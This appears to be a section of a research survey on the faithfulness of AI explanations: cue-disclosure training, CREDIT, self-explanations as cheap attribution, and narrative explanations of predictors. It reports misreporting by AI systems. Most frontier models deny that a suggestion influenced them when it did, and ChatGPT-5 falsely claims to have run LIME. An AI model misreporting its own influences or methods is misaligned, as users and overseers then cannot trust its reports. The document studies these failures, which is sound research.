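Other researchers train the model to disclose an influence, whether or not the model was allowed to use it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would answer without a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the prediction fails, the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers keep the new version only if the prediction then succeeds.

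This training improved detection of the cue's influence by 35 points in models of up to 235 billion parameters, on a measure that penalises both missed influences and false reports. Predictions improved by only 2 points when the altered input was a related question instead of the same question without a cue. The training also did not transfer to cues against an answer instead of for one.

Most users read the answer and not the reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore train the last line of the answer, in which the model states which of the supplied information it relied on, or "none". Their method, CREDIT, has four steps:

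1. The model answers a question that comes with, for example, a user's suggestion, and ends with its statement.
2. The model answers the same question four times without the suggestion.
3. The researchers replace the statement with one that matches the test and leave the reasoning and the answer unchanged.
4. They fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

The suggestion counts as influential if the model adopts it but gives that answer in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model does not adopt it, or if the model gives the same answer in at least three of those runs. The researchers discard cases where the model adopts the suggestion and gives that answer in exactly two of them. For an influential suggestion, the corrected statement names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it".

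They score the statements by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it does not. Always crediting the suggestion, never crediting it and guessing at random all score 0.50. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
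|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Untrained, with the test explained in the prompt | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to disclose in its reasoning: reasoning | 0.74 | 20% | 32% |
| Trained to disclose in its reasoning: final statement | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The model trained to disclose an influence in its reasoning usually did, but its final statement never identified the suggestion as an influence. Leaving the statement out of that model's training made no difference. Shuffling the labels eliminated CREDIT's gain, so the gain did not come merely from learning the format.

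Cheah and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed its answer, and the correlation between its responses and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. The model still didn't mention such words in its explanations until the researchers rewarded it for doing so. Training may have transferred more easily between styles in Doi and colleagues' work because their three tasks all depend on finding one decisive word.

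### The tendency to answer "none"

Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with a correct and a wrong suggestion. The table shows results for five of these models and for Qwen3-8B before and after training.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
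| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven models usually answered "none" even when the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini instead credited most suggestions, whether or not they had changed its answer.

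"None" is usually correct, because suggestions seldom influence these models' answers. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 influential cases in roughly 3,400 responses, so at that rate, always answering "none" would be right about 96% of the time. Training can reinforce this tendency. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of the reward from Cheah and colleagues on data in which about 79% of the cases were non-influential, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. Cheah and colleagues had used equal numbers of influential and non-influential cases, so that always answering "none" would earn no more reward than guessing.

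CREDIT reduces the habit without eliminating it. In one test, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. Without the suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. With the suggestion, the trained model answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote that it had relied on nothing. The model made the opposite error when a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses. It credited the user and wrote that it would not have given that answer otherwise, although it had done so in all four runs without the suggestion.

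Results also depend on which sources of influence the training covers. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. The full method trains on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. It also improved results for two sources absent from training: answers tagged as verified in the question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75) and users who claimed expertise (0.68 to 0.79). It barely improved results for notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions (0.62 to 0.63).

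Anyone who can rerun the model can do better than the trained statement. One extra answer generated without the suggestion reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat inflated because that answer is one of the four used to determine the label. The statement is useful to readers who see only one response, and it avoids the need for repeated runs when a prompt contains many sources.

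### Does a model explain itself better than others do?

A model trained in this way might draw on information about its own processing, or it might learn which inputs usually influence language models. If it draws on its own processing, it should explain its own behavior better than a different model trained on the same examples could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, call this the privileged access hypothesis.

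The test of input effects uses multiple-choice questions that end with a hint, such as "The answer is B". An explainer model must predict whether the target model's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right.

| Target model | Explained by a trained copy of itself | Explained by the other model, trained | Explained by itself, untrained |
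|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. The untrained Qwen model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although Li and colleagues chose the questions so that roughly half the answers would change. Zhou and colleagues observed the same tendency to deny influence.

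The advantage doesn't require knowing how the hint affected the answer. A copy of Qwen can find Qwen's answer without the hint by answering the question itself. If that answer differs from the hint and Qwen generally follows hints, the copy can predict that the hint will change the answer. Llama lacks this shortcut because its knowledge and errors differ from Qwen's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the task resembles earlier tests of whether models can predict their own outputs.

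Two further experiments concern internal processing more directly. In the first, the explainer predicts what happens when researchers replace part of the target's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Qwen predicted its own results correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. But a version of Qwen trained without seeing the replacement activations still reached 59.9%, so most of Qwen's success came from the text and the description of the change.

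In the second experiment, explainers describe what a given pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Having similar internal representations therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. These results are still evidence that explainers can use internal information, but the researchers supplied the activations. A model explaining an ordinary answer would have to find the relevant ones itself.

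Li and colleagues also keep the target model fixed and train only the explainer, which starts as a copy of the target. The explainer's explanations therefore describe the model as it was before training. Zhou and colleagues avoid this mismatch by measuring influence again on each trained model.

### Self-knowledge or general patterns

General patterns can partly predict influence without access to the model. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict influence from the question and the suggested answer, using only cases where the model's answer adopted the suggestion. It gave a randomly chosen influential case a higher score than a non-influential one 78% of the time. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 87%. The statement therefore contains information that the classifier could not get from the text, but this is not necessarily information about the model's processing.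 A model that can predict whether it could have answered a trivia question unaided can often infer whether the suggestion mattered. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe their result as accurate reporting of influence, not introspection.

The words that Doi's models chose leave the same question open. After training on tweets, the 13B model most often named words such as "not" and "hate" in its successful explanations. For news, it named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". Doi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model had not learned one fixed rule. But a person who had never seen the model would probably choose similar words, and the study did not train a second model to explain the first.

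Results for models without special training also seem to conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models. The two findings are compatible if models cannot observe their own settings but their answers and explanations reflect the same habits of judgement. A model that tends to weigh age heavily in a diagnosis may also tend to write that age matters, without observing itself.

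The limited transfer of these methods suggests that at least part of what they teach is specific to the kind of input. When Cheah and colleagues trained models on random words and tested them on statements of a user's opinion, Llama 3.1 8B showed a weak correlation of 0.178 between the statements' influence and their mention in explanations, but Qwen3-8B did not show the effect. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words.

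The distinction matters most when a model relies on something unexpected, as the newsgroup classifier did with the word "Posting". An explanation based on general patterns would then name the wrong words. A stricter test would train an odd rule like this into a model, leave the rule out of the explanation training, and compare the model's account of its answers with the account given by a second model trained on the same explanations.

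## Using a model's own explanation to make attribution cheaper

A language model can explain its own answer in a single call, while attribution methods that alter the input need hundreds or thousands of calls. This matters little for the small predictors behind most narratives, but with a large language model, so many calls can make attribution impractical.

### What attribution costs

The table gives approximate numbers of calls for explaining one output when the input has 21 features, as a loan application might.

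| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, one call per subset | 2,097,152 |
| Kernel SHAP with five reference cases | 2,205 |
| LIME, typical setting | 1,000 |
| SHAP with four random orderings | 440 |
| Erasing one feature at a time | 22 |
| Self-explanation | 1 |

The two SHAP estimates come from AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, who had language models predict bankruptcies and loan repayments. The version that takes less compute adds the features one at a time in four random orders. Each order has 22 steps, from no features to all 21, and each step uses five reference cases to fill in the missing features, so the total is 4 × 22 × 5 = 440.

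Model calls add up quickly over a data set. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculate that explaining 50 examples with LIME takes 50,000 calls, which would cost over $100 with GPT-4o. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect models' answers. The main experiment took 57,000 calls per model (285 questions with 200 subsets each), and the whole study took about 1.4 million. Even so, 200 subsets are few for 100 features, and the paper relies on them only to detect large effects.

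Language models usually sample their output, so the same subset of features can produce different results on different calls. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that Shapley scores may then no longer add up to the change from the baseline. Storing and reusing the first result for each subset restores this property and saves calls.

They also describe a shortcut that computes Shapley values only within a small window of neighbouring features and keeps the others in place. With ten features and windows of three, this takes at most 64 calls (eight windows with eight subsets each) instead of 1,024. However, the scores need not add up, and two features with identical effects can get different scores.

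Another option is to run the attribution method on a smaller, cheaper model than the one being explained. Liu and colleagues first check on a sample of inputs that LIME or SHAP explanations of the small model predict the large model's behaviour at least 90% as well as explanations computed on the large model. For each new input, they then use the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Their headline result is an 88% cut in costs. For GPT-4o, average costs fell to about a ninth for film reviews but only to between a third and a quarter for exam questions, probably because small models disagree with GPT-4o more often on harder questions. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and the check on the sample detects this only on average.

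*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) makes erasure more than 300 times faster by using small stand-in models, reusing stored internal computations, and scoring the text hierarchically instead of testing every passage separately. However, reusing those computations requires access to the model's internals.

### Can a language model produce the scores itself?

Asking a language model for the scores instead of running an attribution method would take the least computation. *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain small models that predict outcomes such as loan default and reoffending. The prompt listed altered copies of a case with the predictor's output for each, and asked which features mattered most. Letters replaced the feature names, so the language model had to work from the numbers rather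 than general knowledge.

When the predictor was a logistic regression, whose weights are known, the language models found the feature with the largest weight 72% of the time on average. They were much worse at ranking several features. On three of the four data sets, the share of features in the correct position fell from 72% for the top feature to 38% for the top four. LIME with 1,000 altered copies was almost perfect. The language models' explanations got worse when the prompt contained 64 copies, while LIME improves with more copies.

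The language models did better than SHAP partly because the test ranks features by weight alone. SHAP correctly gives a heavily weighted feature a score of zero if its value is average, but the test counts that as an error.

Kroeger and colleagues also tried a prompt containing four cases with their explanations from an existing attribution method. By imitating the method, the language models produced explanations about as faithful as its own. For logistic regression this is not hard, because the weights are the same for every case and the language model can copy the ranking from an example. A revised version of the paper, *In-Context Explainers*, adds text classifiers. In one test, GPT-4 used 16 altered copies of an Amazon review to choose words to remove. Removing them changed the classifier's output 35% more than removing random words. For LIME, the figure was 30% with 16 copies and about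 41% with its usual number.

Later studies are less encouraging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Local Explanations for Linear Additive Models* (Menevse, Raza and colleagues, 2027; presented at a conference in July 2026) used predictors that add up one contribution per feature, so the correct scores are known exactly. Language models did not consistently recover these scores. They performed about as well as LIME with few examples in the prompt, but adding more examples either did not help or made the results worse.

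In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loan applications with 24 named features. When the prompt contained the correct feature ranking, the models copied it almost perfectly, with one wrong feature name in 3,000 outputs. Without the ranking, they had to name the four most important features from the applicant's data and the predicted risk. The table shows the average share they got right, compared with 17% for choosing at random.

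| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

XGBoost combines many decision trees, so the important features vary more from one applicant to the next. Examples helped less with XGBoost, as we would expect if the language models partly copy the rankings in those examples.

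A language model might explain its own predictions more accurately than another model's. AlMarri and colleagues asked four open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, whether each feature had a positive, neutral or negative effect on the prediction, and compared the answers with the models' own SHAP values. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, was right for 57% of features on average, and the worst, Qwen 2.5 7B, for 29%. Random guessing would be right for 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models based their answers on the features' names, for example calling "profit" positive whatever its effect in the data.

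These scores are too unreliable to replace attribution, but they might still show an attribution method where to look.

### How ELLMER narrows the search

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* tests this idea on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Its hybrid method, ELLMER, uses self-explanations to choose a few features, then runs a standard attribution method only on those. A feature can be a whole field, such as a camera's model name, or a single word.

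ELLMER has four steps:

1. Ask the language model for its answer and a score for each feature, using three different prompts. One contains only instructions, one asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one includes ten solved examples.
2. Take the $k$ highest-scoring features from each response. For fields, $k$ is half the total number, and for words it is 5.
3. Keep the $k$ features that appear most often across the three lists. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, increase $k$ until they reach 0.5 or every feature is included.
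4. Run the standard method on the selected features.

One of the paper's examples compares two cameras, which the language model correctly judges to be different products:

| Field | Record 1 | Score | Record 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nikon D850 | 0.6 | Nikon D750 | 0.7 |
| Sensor | Full-frame CMOS | 0.2 | CMOS | 0.01 |

There are four fields, so $k$ is 2. Suppose both model names rank highest with two of the prompts, while the second record's model name and the first record's sensor rank highest with the third. The second model name then has three votes, the first has two and the sensor has one, so ELLMER keeps the two model names. Their scores in the table total 1.3, so ELLMER doesn't need to add more fields.

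For the last step, ELLMER can use CERTA, which looks for another record from the first source that the language model does match with record 2, such as a different listing of the Nikon D750. CERTA copies values from that listing into record 1 and checks whether the answer changes. For example, copying the model name turns "D850" into "D750", and the language model should then answer that the records match. CERTA repeats this with other listings. A field's score is the share of changed answers in which CERTA had altered that field.

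The same procedure also produces a counterfactual, which is that the records would match if the first camera were a D750. Without ELLMER, CERTA would also have tried the sensor, alone and together with the model name. Skipping those tests saves little work in this example, but the camera records in the experiments average 229 words, and ELLMER normally searches only five of those words.

Copying values also avoids a problem with deleting text. *LEMON* (2021), which adapts LIME to entity resolution, points out that deletion explains matches much better than non-matches. Deleting an important word makes two matching records less alike, but if the records already differ, deleting "D850" may leave the answer unchanged even though that word is the main reason for it. LEMON therefore also estimates how much each word could contribute towards a match. ELLMER can use LEMON instead of CERTA for scores,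 and MINUN for counterfactuals. MINUN edits one record towards the other until the answer changes.

### Quality and cost

The experiments used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on ten data sets. Seven were public collections of products, beers and restaurants, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers created the other three, which contain fictional books, fictional car parts and artificial records with 105 fields each.

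To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of features from every pair of records, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they measured the language model's F1 score, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. Their faithfulness measure is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of features removed. A smaller area is better, because removing the features the model relied on should make F1 drop sharply from the start.

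They also measured validity, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer when they tried them. These are the results for whole fields:

| Type of explanation | Area under the removal curve | Validity of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanations | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Standard methods and ELLMER | Below 0.1 | 0.82 to 1 |

For single words, the area was 0.13 to 0.31 for self-explanations and again below 0.1 for the other methods. All the differences in faithfulness and validity between self-explanations and standard methods were statistically significant.

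CERTA's advantage in validity comes partly from basing its counterfactuals on changes already found to alter the answer, which helps explain why its validity was 1 on every data set. A model giving a self-explanation proposes a change without testing it. One more call would show whether the change works, and the model could propose another if it doesn't. Comparing CERTA with self-explanations checked this way would be fairer and would still take little compute.

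The removal test also favours standard methods because it resembles the way they compute their scores. Still, a faithful score should predict what the test measures, and the gap is large.

The rankings in self-explanations also depended on the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement between prompts was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. This is a good reason for ELLMER to combine three prompts. The scores conflicted with the same model's counterfactuals as well. At most 5% of the words that a counterfactual changed were among the highest-scoring ones.

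Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was right. For two of the prompts, the area under the curve differed by about 0.47 between the two cases. Adding solved examples reduced the difference to 0.09. ELLMER and the standard methods did about equally well on right and wrong answers. This consistency matters because people often want an explanation when they suspect a mistake.

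ELLMER came close to the standard methods while using far fewer tokens. With CERTA, the average difference in faithfulness was 0.01 and validity was identical. Over all 60 combinations of model, data set and feature type, the standard methods kept a small but statistically significant lead. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to tenfold, while the results section reports 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. ELLMER still takes considerably more computation than a self-explanation.

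The threshold in the third step, set at 0.5, also affects token use. With LEMON and MINUN, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 improved both faithfulness and validity, while raising it further used more tokens for almost no benefit. With CERTA, the threshold made little difference.

It is less clear how much of ELLMER's success comes from the self-explanations. The paper does not test a version that searches five random words, or one that picks the fields where the two records differ. The second version would also have found the model names in the Nikon example.

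### How models say they made their scores

The researchers also asked each model to describe exactly how it had calculated its scores and counterfactuals. They collected 20 responses per model about the fictional books and car parts.

- Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that it had not run LIME itself. Fields that differed between the records got positive scores, fields that agreed got negative ones, and general knowledge determined the sizes.
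- ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas. In several responses, however, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or the product of a simple rule.
- Llama gave a different method from one record to the next, including word similarity, the difference between two values and variants of LIME or SHAP.

ChatGPT-5's claim cannot be true, since the scores came from a single response. Yet its scores were the most faithful of the three models', so a false description of the method does not make the scores useless. Claude's description is more believable, but it is also a self-explanation that nobody checked against what the model had computed.

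### Features that no self-explanation names

ELLMER's main risk is that it can miss a feature completely. If a language model relies on a seller's code in a product listing but none of the three self-explanations includes it, the standard method never tests the code. The threshold doesn't prevent this because it uses the model's own scores, so a model that gives high scores to the wrong features will pass. The full method could have found the code, so the shortcut is riskiest for the unexpected influences that attribution is most useful for detecting.

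A few extra calls could reduce this risk. A developer could add some random features to the selection, or change only the features outside it and see whether the answer changes. Training the model to give better self-explanations could also help.

ELLMER produces scores and counterfactuals, not prose. Someone who wants a written explanation would still have to pass these results to a narrator, which might misread them.

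### Using stated reasons as features

ELLMER can only score parts of the input, while a self-explanation may cite something broader, such as the sarcastic tone of a review. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses such reasons directly as features. The language model classifies a text, lists the factors behind its answer and gives each one a weight. LAMP then changes the weights slightly and prompts the model with them to get a new probability. After several rounds, it fits a linear model, as LIME does, to estimate how much each factor's weight affects the probability. LAMP usually combines the stated reasons into five factors, which limits the number of model calls and makes the results easier to read than scores for single words.

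However, the text never changes. If the prompt increases the weight given to sarcasm and the model lowers its probability of a positive review, it may simply be following the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore present LAMP as a test of whether a model's predictions respond consistently to its stated reasons, and do not claim that those reasons produced the original answer.

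## Grounded and ungrounded explanations compared

Most studies of grounded explanations have no ungrounded version to compare them with. For example, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, used a language model to explain predictions of whether psychiatric patients would return to an emergency department within 30 days. Two evaluators checked 100 narratives against the SHAP scores and patient records, and each found 99 accurate. The narratives matched the scores very closely, but the study had no ungrounded version, so it cannot show what the scores added.

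### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest design produces two explanations of each prediction with the same language model, instructions and length limit, and includes attribution scores in only one of the prompts. Both prompts should contain everything else, such as the prediction and the average values, because this information could improve the text on its own. Two further versions help to interpret any difference. For the household energy forecast, the four versions would be:

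| Version | What the reader gets | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | Prose based on the household's data and the forecast | How far general knowledge goes |
| Grounded | Prose based on the same prompt plus SHAP scores | Whether the scores improve the text |
| Shuffled | Prose based on the same scores, assigned to the wrong features | Whether the improvement depends on correct scores |
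| Scores alone | The SHAP table | Whether prose adds anything |

If readers rate the shuffled version as highly as the grounded one, they are probably responding to the presence of numbers rather than their content. Researchers would also need to check the shuffled texts, since Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that language models sometimes change implausible signs back.

Ratings alone are not enough to judge explanations. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but were 13.12% worse at predicting the detector's output after seeing LIME explanations than before.

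A better test is to have readers predict the predictor's output for a changed input, then run the predictor to check. For example, readers might estimate the energy forecast if last week's use had been the average 180 kWh instead of 215 kWh. In the earlier example, the forecast falls from 196 to 173 kWh. An ungrounded explanation could be right by chance that high use raises the forecast, but it could not reliably give the size of the effect. Most questions should involve returning features to their baseline values, because attribution scores do not necessarily predict the effects of other changes.

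### Energy forecasts with and without scores

Among studies of narratives, the one by Lukassen and colleagues comes closest to this design. They used four models to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Three were machine-learning models (XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network), and the fourth was SARIMAX, a classical statistical model for time series.

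The researchers chose three weeks and had GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 explain each forecast using up to eight prompting strategies. For the machine-learning models, the prompt contained SHAP scores, LIME scores or no scores. The SARIMAX prompts contained no scores. Each explanation could have at most 200 words and six bullet points. This produced 660 explanations, which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table gives the averages for the three machine-learning models, with 198 explanations in each row.

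| Scores in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

The presence and type of attribution scores significantly affected only the explanations' relevance to experts, and the effect was small. Lukassen and colleagues measure effects with omega-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. For relevance to experts, the attribution scores accounted for 2% of the variation and the choice of language model for 50%. On the other three criteria, the language model accounted for 20% to 38%, and the attribution scores for practically none. DeepSeek-R1's explanations had an average rating of 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama's 3.90, but DeepSeek-R1 was also one of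 the judges and may have favoured its own writing.

The overall averages hide differences in how well the language models used the scores:

| Language model | Experts, no scores | Experts, SHAP | Lay users, no scores | Lay users, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.33 | 4.51 | 4.61 | 4.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.79 | 4.13 | 4.26 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.35 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.01 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions do not make explanations more relevant to lay users. But attributions did increase relevance by a statistically significant amount with DeepSeek-R1, the highest-rated of the three language models they tested. All three models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of attributions.

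The prompting strategy mattered more than the attribution scores. The best strategy, which combines seven drafts into one text, averaged 4.44, while a plain prompt averaged 4.35 and used about a seventh as many tokens. The paper also concludes that chain-of-thought prompting makes explanations worse, but that condition left out DeepSeek-R1, the highest-rated language model, because it already reasons step by step. Leaving it out would lower the average even if chain-of-thought prompting had no effect.

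### What the ratings measured

The accuracy ratings are hard to compare because the judges were told to assess only the information in the prompt and not to penalise anything missing from it. An ungrounded explanation could therefore get full marks for correctly restating the forecast and the predictor's usual error. If it also claimed that the time of year lowered the forecast, the judges had no attribution score to check the claim against. A grounded explanation contains more statements that the judges could find wrong. The average ratings of 4.49 without attribution scores and 4.53 with SHAP therefore measure different things, and neither measures faithfulness to the predictor.

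Helpfulness meant only whether a lay reader could judge how close the forecast was likely to be to the true value, which is an unusually narrow definition. The error figures in every prompt help with that judgement, but attribution scores do not. Because of the 200-word limit, describing the scores may even have left less room for the error figures. This could explain why helpfulness was nominally highest without scores, though the difference may also be due to chance.

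The results for SARIMAX also suggest that the judges rewarded readable text more than information about the predictor. Its prompts contained a full statistical summary of the model, including its coefficients, but its explanations averaged 4.10, while explanations of the other predictors without feature scores averaged between 4.16 and 4.39. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that language models find coefficients harder to put into plain language than feature scores.

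Such ratings can miss omissions, as an example in the paper shows. The forecast is 175 kWh, 23 kWh above the baseline of 152. The explanation attributes about +12 kWh to last week's use, −8 to the season and +3 to a holiday. Each figure matches the prompt, but together they account for only 7 of the 23 kWh, and the explanation does not mention the rest.

A ceiling effect may have hidden some differences, since accuracy averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. The scores made a clear difference only to relevance to experts, which had the lowest ratings and so the most room for improvement. But a ceiling effect cannot explain every result, because DeepSeek-R1's ratings for lay users rose from an already high 4.61.

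Using only three weeks is a bigger problem. The 594 explanations in the main comparison cover nine forecasts (three predictors in three weeks), with 66 explanations of each. Generating more explanations of the same forecast averages out differences in wording but reveals little about other forecasts. None of the three weeks contained a public holiday. Household electricity use is also easy to reason about, so a language model without scores could guess much of what a sensible predictor would rely on. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that less intuitive subjects might produce different results.

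### Clinical narratives compared with SHAP alone

*NEURON* reports a much larger difference, but for a different comparison. Its predictors estimate whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model rated two kinds of explanation from 0 to 1: the SHAP scores written out as text, and narratives that combine SHAP scores with the patient's clinical notes, a medical terminology and published danger thresholds for each measurement.

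| Criterion | SHAP as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Overall | 0.558 | 0.807 |

More than half of the overall difference comes from sensemaking, which the paper defines partly as constructing an interpretive narrative. A list of scores can hardly do well on that criterion. The faithfulness ratings were almost equal.

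The study therefore compares prose with numbers and does not test grounded prose against ungrounded prose. A narrative based on the same notes and thresholds but without SHAP scores might have received equally high ratings. The sample narrative cites poor kidney function and low blood oxygen, which would worry a doctor whichever features the predictor relied on. All 30 runs used the same patient data and SHAP scores, so the reported confidence intervals do not reflect differences between patients.

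### Comparisons in applied fields

*Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison in medicine. GPT-4o wrote reports on 120 intensive-care admissions, interpreting each patient's risk of death and recommending examinations and treatment. Three prompts and three sets of inputs produced 1,080 reports in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored them from 0 to 100 for clinical quality. Its scores had agreed closely with clinicians' scores on an earlier set of 90 reports.

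| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With predicted risk and SHAP | Gain from adding SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 1.0 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 4.5 |
| Detailed, over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 0.2 |

The version that adds only the predicted risk shows how much of the improvement came from the prediction and how much from SHAP. Under the five-turn prompt, for example, most of the small improvement came from the prediction. Yeh and colleagues tested both richer versions against patient data alone but not against each other, so it is unclear which of the gains in the last column are statistically significant. Replacing the simple prompt with the five-turn one raised the score by about 20 points, far more than SHAP did with any prompt.

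Yeh and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect in the five-turn condition. They also suggest that SHAP adds little when a patient's measurements are obviously extreme and may be more useful in borderline cases. But their scale measures the quality of clinical information, so a report with excellent advice can score well even if it misdescribes what the predictor relied on.

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) compares GPT-5.6-sol's explanations of fraud risk scores with and without a fixed workflow. Dou and Cao asked the model why a payment's risk score differed from those of similar payments, and it analysed 300 simulated payments three times under each condition. The workflow computes SHAP scores, selects similar payments whose risk scores differ by at least 0.2, and links each claim to a piece of evidence.

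All 900 guided runs followed this procedure. Without the workflow, only 1.8% of runs chose suitable comparison payments, and none linked claims to numbered evidence. But both criteria were the workflow's own rules, which the unguided model had never received. The results show that the workflow makes the analysis consistent, but they don't show that its explanations are more faithful.

Some of the unguided explanations were also grounded, because the language model had access to the predictor's files and used SHAP without being told to in 475 of the 900 runs (52.8%). A fair comparison would have to block such an agent's access to the predictor in the ungrounded condition. Dou and Cao do not report whether the unguided explanations that used SHAP were better than the others.

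In one example, a language model was asked why a payment's risk score differed from those of other payments. It used SHAP both with and without the workflow but gave different answers. The payment scored 0.93. Without the workflow, the model compared it with payments whose scores also averaged 0.93, and named the amount as the strongest signal. With the workflow, it compared the payment with others that averaged 0.38. The amount had raised those scores too, so the model attributed the difference mainly to the customer's one-day and seven-day averages. Only the answer produced with the workflow addressed the question.

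In *eX-NIDS* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama 3 explained, without attribution scores, why a system had flagged network traffic as malicious. With a basic prompt, some explanations cited feature values that did not match the input. GPT-4 almost always referred correctly to features that were present, while Llama 3 did so only about 80% of the time. A SHAP table that listed the values might reduce these errors, but so might checking the explanations against the input. Neither would show whether the detector had relied on the features in the explanation.

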